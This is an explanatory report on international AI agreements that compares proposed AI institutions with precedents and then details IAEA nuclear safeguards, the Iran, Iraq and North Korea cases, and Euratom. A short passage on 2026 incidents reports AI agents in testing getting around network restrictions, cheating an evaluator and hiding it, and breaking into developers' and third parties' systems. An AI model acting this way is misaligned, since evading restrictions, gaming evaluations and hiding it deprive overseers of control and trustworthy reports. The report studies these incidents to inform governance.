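# International agreements on AI: precedents, current proposals and the route through regional hubs

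## What an international AI agreement would have to do

An international agreement on AI is an arrangement in which states, sometimes together with companies, accept common rules or institutions for developing, testing and using AI systems. Most proposals concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next. Because the frontier moves so quickly, lawmakers look for something they can measure, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Ansari, *Hardware-Level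 Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

National law alone leaves at least three problems. A company may build a system in one country that someone in a second country uses to attack a third, and no single regulator has authority over everyone involved. Governments also hesitate to restrain their own developers while rivals press ahead. Companies that sell across borders, meanwhile, would rather meet one set of rules than thirty. Because these problems differ, two governments that both want "an international body for AI" may have quite different bodies in mind.

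### Five tasks and their precedents

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models by function. Ho and colleagues group eight functions into four hypothetical bodies. The two lists overlap heavily and, for comparing cases, can be reduced to five tasks.

| Task | Models among the seven | Bodies among the four | Precedents |
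|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Set standards | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Organization for Standardization |
| Check compliance | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, possibly | International Atomic Energy Agency |
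| Respond to violations and emergencies | Enforcement; stabilization and emergency response | No separate body | World Trade Organization (disputes); World Health Organization (alerts) |
| Share benefits | International joint research; distribution of benefits or access | Frontier AI Collaborative; AI Safety Project | CERN; Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance |

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* has a similar list and adds "red lines", or outright prohibitions. It draws partly on Maas and Villalobos, so it does not independently confirm their list.

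**Assessing the science.** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research and tells governments what scientists know about the climate, without prescribing policy. For the assessment that Ho and colleagues cite, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives then review the key documents line by line, and any changes they request must be consistent with the underlying scientific report.

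AI probably cannot support the same procedure yet. Maas and Villalobos report two objections: almost two decades of multilateral climate assessments preceded the IPCC, and companies hold much of the data that researchers on digital technology need. An early attempt also went badly. France and Canada proposed what became the Global Partnership on AI, apparently as an IPCC for AI. According to Backovsky and Bryson (2023), in *Going Nuclear?*, the Trump administration demanded a clause that kept the partnership away from "developing high-level AI norms or policy", and the steering committee read it so broadly that the partnership's experts could not study governance at all for three years. Bryson was one of those experts, so this is a first-hand account but also a complaint from someone the clause restricted.

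The nearest equivalent today is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings, which lets it work fast but means that they lack governments' approval. For example, the panel published a brief on a July 2026 incident by 21 September, but no government has approved it.

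**Setting standards.** A standard is a published specification of requirements or test methods. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, explains that a standard can define how an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) proves its identity and what records it must leave, but cannot determine who has to comply, who inspects, or what the penalty is for not complying.

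Standard-setting is also slow, especially with many members. But von Ingersleben, whose work Maas and Villalobos summarise, found that American and Chinese engineers readily collaborate on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. If that holds, test methods are a more promising place to start than declarations of values.

**Checking compliance.** Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a party keeps its commitments. Ho and colleagues describe a scale of intrusiveness. States may simply report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. An outside body may review whether each country has adequate rules and, in some cases, enforces them, as aviation and financial-crime bodies do. Or inspectors may enter facilities, as they do under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which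 use accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The more intrusive the checks, the harder it is to get states to accept them. AI verification also faces a technical gap. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for overseeing compute and found that those a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant metering on the chip, are the least mature.

**Responding to violations.** Detecting violations achieves little unless they have consequences. The usual response short of force is a market-access condition, a rule that only products, firms or countries meeting a standard may trade in a market. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse AI imports from countries without international certification, much as they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that fall short of aviation standards. Other proposals would adapt Interpol's "red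 notice" to warn governments about a dangerous system. Nindler's proposal, reviewed by Maas and Villalobos, would let the UN Security Council authorise force in extreme cases.

Emergencies need a response even when nobody has broken a rule. Precedents include the World Health Organization's declarations of international health emergencies and the 1986 convention that obliges states to give early notice of a nuclear accident. Maas and Villalobos rightly raise the open question of whether governments could coordinate fast enough to contain an AI system already in use.

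**Sharing benefits.** CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. Researchers from many countries use its particle accelerators and share the results. It illustrates benefit-sharing through joint research, but "CERN for AI" has become a label for nearly opposite designs, which differ in who can take part. Slusallek, a German computer scientist, proposed an open laboratory where collaborators share data and knowledge freely. Miotti's proposal, also in the survey by Maas and Villalobos, is for a closed consortium running the world's only advanced AI facility, with a global moratorium barring everyone else from exceeding a compute limit. Ho and colleagues propose a more modest AI Safety Project, a joint programme of safety research with access to companies' models. They concede that it might draw safety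 researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

Sharing benefits can also mean giving countries access to finished AI services. Gavi negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, and a Frontier AI Collaborative might do something similar for AI. Access would also reward governments for joining, since those with no frontier developer have little other reason to accept inspections. But the same systems may help attackers, and access alone does little for countries that lack electricity, schooling or local firms.

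One organisation may not be suited to all of these functions, because a body that governments trust to summarise research may lose that trust if it also hands out penalties. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), for which the company commissioned studies of the main precedents, concludes that working out which functions AI needs matters more than choosing the best single analogy. Microsoft sells AI worldwide and has an obvious interest in consistent rules, but the academic catalogues support this conclusion.

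### Legal forms

The tasks say nothing about how firmly states bind themselves. Four forms recur in the debate:

- A binding treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it. It may or may not come with inspectors.
- A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions first and leaves detailed rules to later protocols. The UN climate convention of 1992 worked this way; binding emission targets came with the Kyoto Protocol five years later.
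- A voluntary standard binds nobody by itself. The Codex Alimentarius, an international collection of food standards, is a well-known example.
- Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country accepts test results or certificates issued in another. The countries may keep separate laws, but they have to trust each other's laboratories.

An agreement's legal force does not always match its practical effect. Many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, still adopt its standards because they see an advantage in them. Treaties can fail for lack of verification, which negotiators never secured for the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments have also become somewhat less keen on treaties. Maas and Villalobos note a shift in American practice towards non-binding agreements, and Microsoft contrasts the treaty-based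 organisations of the 1940s with today's overlapping mix of formal and informal bodies.

AI governance so far has relied mostly on voluntary instruments. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a China-based organisation with contributors from several countries, lists dozens. The main ones are these:

- The OECD AI Principles, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, set out broad values and policy recommendations for trustworthy AI.
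- The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, from the UN's education and science agency UNESCO, offers member states ethical guidance, along with tools for judging their own readiness.
- The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, have produced joint declarations by governments and a set of safety commitments by companies.
- The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which companies may choose to adopt.

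None of these instruments gives an inspector the right to enter a laboratory, and none attaches a penalty to a broken promise.

### Why demand grew in 2026

The incidents of 2026 made that weakness harder to ignore. Between May and July, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Anthropic, another developer, reported that its systems had reached third parties' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access, and Australia's prime minister confirmed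 that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health-statistics portal. Biometric Update points out that all this happened during testing, before any customer had the systems. An agreement that covered only products on sale would have missed every case. The panel adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. This is a strong argument for shared reporting but a weaker one for a new inspectorate, because the panel's first reading of the break-in is that it was a lapse in basic cybersecurity practice, and the panel declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. Even so, on the day the panel's brief appeared, 22 countries called for exploring an international institution to set standards and enable verification, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

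### Regional hubs and two routes to a global regime

One way to reach an international agreement on AI is to create a new global institution. Another is to start with regional hubs, which are bodies or centres that each serve a group of countries in one region. The term "regional hub" covers three quite different jobs.

A rule-maker writes requirements for its region. The European Union is the clearest case, because its AI Act is law. The African Union's AI strategy and the guides from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) coordinate policy but are not binding. Regional rules can also affect what companies do elsewhere, because a company that must satisfy European law may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere. Scholars call this pattern the Brussels effect.

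A testing centre runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. At national level, government-backed AI institutes do this work, under names such as AI Safety Institute or AI Security Institute. A regional centre could pool the work for countries too small to staff their own institutes. It might offer a testbed, which is a facility or programme for testing AI systems under agreed conditions. In a regulatory sandbox, by contrast, a regulator supervises the trial of a product and sometimes relaxes the rules for it, so a firm may leave without any result that a foreign authority could use.

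A training centre teaches officials and engineers to write rules, run tests and read the results. Without these skills, countries can do little with a seat in a meeting. At a June 2026 meeting of the group that writes security standards for the UN's telecommunication agency, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, according to Biometric Update. That turnout is progress, but critics cited by Maas and Villalobos warn of a "paradox of participation", in which poorer countries take part on the surface without the resources to shape the outcome.

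A global regime could come about in two ways. One is for states to found a global body first and have national and regional authorities carry out its rules. Everyone would then work from the same text, and countries without AI developers would have a say from the start. But negotiations among so many states are slow and tend to produce only what the least willing will accept.

The second route is for national and regional bodies to begin on their own and connect later, through common test methods, mutual recognition or eventually a treaty. Ho and colleagues think that urgent risks may need smaller groups like these at first, but warn that they can make it harder to enlist other countries afterwards. China is the obvious difficulty, because a group without it would exclude a large share of frontier development. This route also requires test results to be comparable between centres. If two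 centres test the same model and disagree about whether it is safe, a mutual-recognition agreement would oblige one of them to admit a model that had failed its own tests.

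## The International Atomic Energy Agency: how nuclear inspection works

The International Atomic Energy Agency, based in Vienna, is the precedent that proposals for international AI agreements cite most often. It has 180 member states, and its inspectors visit civilian nuclear plants in most of the countries that have them. Governments accepted those visits in return for help with reactors, nuclear fuel and medical uses of radiation.

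### The bargain

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The Soviet Union had rejected a much more ambitious American plan in 1946, under which an international authority would have owned the world's most dangerous nuclear plants. Eisenhower suggested instead that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an agency that would store it and supply it to other countries for civilian use. Secrecy had already failed as a policy, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. American companies also hoped to sell reactors abroad.

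Negotiators agreed the founding text, the Statute of the IAEA (1956), within three years, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. The agency's objectives under the Statute are to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance serves no military purpose. Under the clause that Fisher (2023) quotes, the agency's early inspection powers covered only materials and equipment that it had supplied or supervised, unless the parties to a deal, or the state itself, asked for safeguards. A country that built its own reactor and mined its own uranium therefore did not have to accept inspections.

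The store of uranium stayed small because suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly. The United States signed dozens of bilateral agreements that gave its own officials inspection rights, and in the 1960s it began to transfer that work to the IAEA. So some of the inspecting started at national level, even though the IAEA is the standard example of a global body. Regional inspectorates, Euratom in Europe and later a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency, also did some of the inspecting.

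The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended inspection to most of the world. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, wherever it came from. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, promise to negotiate disarmament and do not have to accept inspection. All parties have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model inspection agreement for the treaty in 1971, about 17 years after Eisenhower's speech.

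These terms were unequal, and they succeeded because of particular circumstances. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but both feared more countries getting nuclear weapons, and the Soviet government feared a West German bomb most. A few suppliers controlled reactors and enriched uranium, so they could refuse to sell to anyone who turned inspectors away. The material also suited inspection, since it takes large plants to make and gives off radiation that instruments can measure. (A later section covers whether AI shares any of these conditions.) West Germany and Japan still worried that inspectors would learn commercial secrets, or burden their industries while American competitors were not inspected. The United States and Britain eased that worry by offering to open civilian plants of their own to inspection.

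### From the state's declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards begin when a state that joins the treaty declares to the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors visit each plant to check that it matches the design, because an extra pipe or a hidden room could let an operator remove material without it passing a measuring point.

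The operator then keeps accounts of its nuclear material. It divides the plant into "material balance areas" and records all the material that enters or leaves each one. Usually once a year, it stops work and measures the material present. A national authority collects these records and sends them to the IAEA in Vienna.

The agency relies on seals and cameras between visits. After measuring a container's contents, inspectors put a tamper-evident seal on it so that they need only check the seal next time. Cameras watch the places where material could leave, such as the pool where used fuel cools. If a seal is broken or the footage has a gap, inspectors can no longer trust the old measurement and may have to repeat it, although neither by itself proves that material was removed.

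During an inspection, staff compare the plant's records with the reports in Vienna, count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. On routine inspections, they may go only to agreed points in a plant. If the agency suspects something elsewhere, it can request a "special inspection", but inspectors can enter only if the state lets them in. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). That averages about ten days per site, although a big reprocessing plant takes far more time than a research reactor.

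Analysts in Vienna then combine the findings from all of a country's plants with satellite images, trade records, scientific publications and information from other governments, and check whether the evidence is consistent. For example, a country that buys equipment for making centrifuges but declares no enrichment would need to explain the purchase. In describing the current *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) notes a greater emphasis on the "State as a whole" since the previous edition of 2001.

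The IAEA draws conclusions each year about states' nuclear material. For 2024, it did so for 175 of the 190 states in which it applied safeguards. In 75 of them, it found that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for material the state had declared. The remaining 15 states had old agreements designed for countries with little nuclear material, which give the agency too few powers to reach a conclusion.

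Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure for serious problems. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. An opinion article, ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), points out that the text reads "shall report", but in practice the Board decides what counts as reportable non-compliance and how long to wait. In 2004, for instance, the Board learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium, but it made no finding of non-compliance.

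### The limits of accounting

The central check is a subtraction:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 350 kg left. If the operator measures 349 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Such gaps occur even when nobody has diverted material, because every instrument has some error, and material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste. Inspectors must therefore judge whether a gap is larger than measurement error would explain.

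Inspectors also need to know how much nuclear material would matter. The IAEA uses "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which someone could make a first nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Uranium enriched to 60% contains that much uranium-235 in about 42 kg of material.

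Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to handle roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the yearly balance for a plant of that size has an uncertainty of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A thief could take enough plutonium for several bombs and the shortfall would still look like ordinary error.

The test is statistically weak. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, and inspectors tolerate a false alarm in 5% of years, they would investigate only gaps above about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). Removing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. The loss would have to reach roughly 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the test to detect it 95% of the time.

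More frequent accounts help somewhat. One per cent of a month's throughput is under 7 kg, so a monthly balance has a fair chance of revealing a large, sudden theft. It is much less useful against someone who takes a little each month, especially if the instruments always err in the same direction, because those errors add up over the year. A big plant therefore needs cameras, seals and on-site inspectors as well as accurate accounts, and the agency cannot promise certainty even about material that a state has declared.

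### Money and staff

Nuclear verification costs the IAEA less than €1 million a year for each state under safeguards. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots it €171.4 million for 2026, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. The agency's total budget is €759 million, including voluntary contributions, technical cooperation and work it is still seeking funds for. It employs roughly 2,500 people, of whom only a few hundred are inspectors.

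The agency's funding has not kept up with its work. It applies safeguards to a record amount of material, but member states held the 2026 budget at the 2025 level in cash terms, 3.8% a year less than the agency had proposed to keep pace with prices. Some states also pay late. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, put unpaid contributions to the regular budget at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, and warned of a serious risk to the agency's liquidity.

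### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq exposed the biggest gap in the system. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and through the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel and found it all present. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at undeclared sites. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, the same complex the inspectors were visiting, but they had no right to enter the other buildings there.

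The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors far wider powers, including access to any site. Over the following years the IAEA found and dismantled the nuclear programme. The Security Council imposed these terms on a defeated country, so they are weak evidence of what a state would accept voluntarily.

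In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state may add to its existing safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They may also wipe surfaces with cloth and have laboratories test it for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

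Because of the protocol, the agency can vouch for all the nuclear material in some countries, but only for declared material in others. The protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force, but the states that cause the most concern can stay out or leave. Iran applied it without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes with Western governments.

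The agency also achieved one of its better results in Iraq. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own search later found no such programme.

### North Korea and Syria

North Korea shows that detection can work well and still achieve little. The country first let inspectors in in 1992, and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and so probably had more than it had declared. American satellite photographs pointed to two waste sites that might settle the question, and the IAEA requested a special inspection of them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would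 leave the treaty.

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider and imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme after that test, more than 13 years after the agency had caught the false declaration. No inspector has worked in the country since 2009.

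In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour in Syria, which American officials later said had been a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria cleared the site before allowing inspectors to visit once, in June 2008. They found traces of uranium that Syria had not declared, and Syria then refused further access. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and its Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Cooperation improved only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the General Assembly in October 2025 of renewed inspection efforts in Syria.

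### Iran up to late 2026

Iran has tested every part of the system, and its case is still open. An opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) reports that Iran ignored most of the demands the Council made between 2006 and 2010. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept closer inspection, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and the UN sanctions returned in 2025.

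Inspectors had meanwhile been asking about uranium traces at three places that Iran had never declared. According to Nonproarchive (2025), an IAEA report of May 2025 concluded that the sites had belonged to an undeclared programme until the early 2000s, and that Iran had obstructed the inquiry, partly by cleaning up sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined.

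The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation and has since allowed occasional visits to undamaged plants but none to the bombed ones. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo that September on how inspections might resume. A second war, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, made resuming them even harder.

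The agency is most worried about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% of weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it when the bombing began. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is the basis for the figure in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but cannot check. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before inspectors were due to see it. As Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out, a failure to verify is a gap in oversight and does not prove that anyone diverted material. Grossi told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring had shown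 no sign of rebuilding, but added that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

The Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, after postponing the step three times. Russia and China voted against. Within ten days they also vetoed an American-backed text on monitoring the existing sanctions (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026).

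By late November there had been no progress. The Bushehr power plant was the only place in Iran that inspectors had visited in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister had ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the inspections were meant to show how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear programme argued that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

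The worry about targeting has some basis, since a list of what survived would help anyone planning another attack. Grossi replies that no state may suspend its legal obligations on its own. He is probably right about the law, but that does not give his inspectors access to the sites.

### What the agency can enforce

The IAEA can impose few penalties itself. Under its Statute, it can stop its assistance, ask for the return of material it supplied and suspend a member's privileges. None of this hurts a state that has built its own programme and no longer needs the agency's help.

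Suppliers have more influence. Since 1992 the main exporters of nuclear technology, who coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it accepts safeguards on all its material. This works much like a market-access condition and gives countries that want nuclear power a strong reason to cooperate. But the suppliers can make exceptions. In 2008 they exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty, largely because the United States wanted closer relations with it.

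Beyond that, enforcement depends on the Security Council. A binding decision needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which are also the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states. A government with a permanent member on its side is therefore fairly safe from UN penalties, even when the inspectors have strong evidence against it.

To get around this, *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* proposes that the Security Council adopt generic resolutions in advance, requiring any state that the IAEA later finds in non-compliance to temporarily suspend enrichment and other sensitive work. The suspension would then not depend on a new vote, which an ally of the accused state could veto. But the permanent members would first have to vote to give up their ability to protect an ally in this way, and they have never done so.

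It is hard to tell how much safeguards have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The Board has found only six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Supporters can argue that inspection deterred others and let neighbours trust one another enough to forgo nuclear weapons. Sceptics can answer that most states never wanted a bomb and would have passed any inspection. Both are probably partly right. The agency's record is strongest with governments that want to prove their good faith, as most of its members do, and weakest with the few that decide a bomb is worth the consequences.

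## Regional nuclear inspectorates in Europe and South America

The IAEA shares its inspection work with one regional body in Europe and another in South America. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has inspected civilian nuclear plants in Western Europe for almost as long as the IAEA has existed. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) began similar work in South America in the early 1990s. Latin American governments had already agreed to a regional ban on nuclear weapons in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

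### Euratom's powers

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957, and it took effect the following January. The six countries were short of energy and wanted American uranium. The United States, then the largest supplier, would export it only to buyers who kept it in civilian use and could trace it. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a European Commission legal officer writing in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), gives this condition as the main reason for Euratom's safeguards. Another aim of the safeguards was to keep West Germany from building a bomb.

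The European Commission employs the inspectors. Plant operators report to it directly, and their governments have no right to intervene. Inspectors may at any time enter any place, see any data and speak to anyone who handles nuclear material, as far as their checks require. The Commission has to consult a government about each inspector only once, before the inspector's first posting to that country. If anyone blocks an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice to order it, and the president must decide within three days. By contrast, no court can hear the IAEA's disputes with states, and nobody has ever used the arbitration panels that its agreements provide for.

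The Commission can also punish operators by issuing a warning, withdrawing special benefits, putting a plant under outside administration or taking away its nuclear material. Mildenstein lists eight cases between 1990 and 2006, seven of which ended in warnings. In the eighth, the Commission put a German company, ANF, under administration. So few cases could mean that operators mostly comply or that the Commission is reluctant to punish them.

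Euratom's task is also narrower than the IAEA's. Its inspectors check whether material goes to the use its owner declared, rather than whether anyone is making a bomb. France, for example, can remove material from Euratom's oversight by assigning it to its weapons programme. The inspectors also do not routinely take the environmental samples that might reveal undeclared work. They do, however, inspect civilian plants in France, which has no obligation under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to admit the IAEA. A European Commission (2025) regulation introduced that July requires designers of certain complex plants to plan for inspection from the start.

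### The dispute over whose findings count

Euratom became an obstacle when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the mid-1960s. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens, in their plants. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons demanded that their own safeguards count as equal to the IAEA's. The Soviet government insisted on IAEA inspection in every Euratom country except France.

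*Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006) is by the man who led the American side of the informal talks that broke the deadlock. The first American draft, in August 1965, asked states only to cooperate in applying IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards". An American official then suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like the outside accountants who check the books. West Germany and Italy were unconvinced, so the next American draft, in 1966, left out inspection.

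Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat, proposed a way round their objections. States would have to accept IAEA safeguards, but could do so "either individually or together with other states". Euratom's members could therefore negotiate as a group, and the treaty did not have to mention Euratom. Neither delegation was authorised to make this offer, so each reported the draft to its own capital as the other side's idea. Bunn is describing his own success, but a document from the time fits his account. Schaetzel (1967), in *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*, accepted on Washington's behalf what he called the Soviet draft, because it would let Euratom's members negotiate collectively.

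Those members then signed the treaty but delayed ratifying it until they had inspection terms they liked. Bunn points out that this gave them considerable leverage over the IAEA's 1971 model safeguards agreement, which became the basis for inspections in other countries too. A regional group thus influenced the global rules, mainly by threatening to stay out.

### Two inspectorates in one plant

Euratom and the IAEA needed seven rounds of talks to agree on how to work together. They and seven member states signed the agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973, and it took effect in 1977. Under Article 3 of *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany…* (1973), the IAEA verifies the "findings of the Community's system of safeguards" and must take independent measurements to do so.

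At a factory that makes reactor fuel, for example, the operator sends its records to Euratom, which checks them, keeps central accounts and reports to the IAEA every month. The two inspectorates examine the plant's design together. Before an inspection, Euratom tells the IAEA which items it will check, so the IAEA can decide whether to attend. IAEA inspectors watch Euratom's inspectors work and take samples from the same randomly chosen batches. If watching is not enough, the IAEA inspectors may carry out further checks they consider essential and urgent.

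When the agreement was new, IAEA official David Fischer wrote in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement* that the agency could lay a "thin" layer of sampling over Euratom's "fatter" one and still get the assurance it needed. Suppose Euratom measures 100 items and the IAEA remeasures 20 of them, chosen at random. If ten of Euratom's 100 results are false, the IAEA's sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance is 20%. Sampling is therefore likely to expose an inspectorate that is regularly careless or dishonest, but likely to miss a single false entry. It also works only if Euratom's staff cannot predict which items the IAEA will pick.

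The agreement also protects the IAEA's independence by allowing its Board to report to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, even if Euratom is satisfied. The agreement limits how much the IAEA inspects each plant under normal conditions, but the limit applies only while Euratom keeps up its own agreed inspection effort.

For years, however, the IAEA and Euratom mostly duplicated each other's work. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that the IAEA was spending 650 person-days a year at one plant that made fuel from uranium and plutonium. The IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990, and Euratom probably took at least as many, although about half the combined total would have been enough. Each was also developing its own video surveillance system.

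The IAEA and Euratom changed the arrangement in 1992 under the principle of "one job, one person". A single inspector from either body can now make some of the routine visits to an ordinary power reactor. Euratom staff can install and remove the surveillance cameras. The cameras have tamper-evident seals and location devices, so the IAEA can check that nobody has interfered with them or put them in the wrong place. The two bodies review the footage together in Luxembourg. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told his Board that its members would accept a partnership of this kind but would not accept the agency delegating its own tasks. The IAEA had to have enough information to reach its own conclusion.

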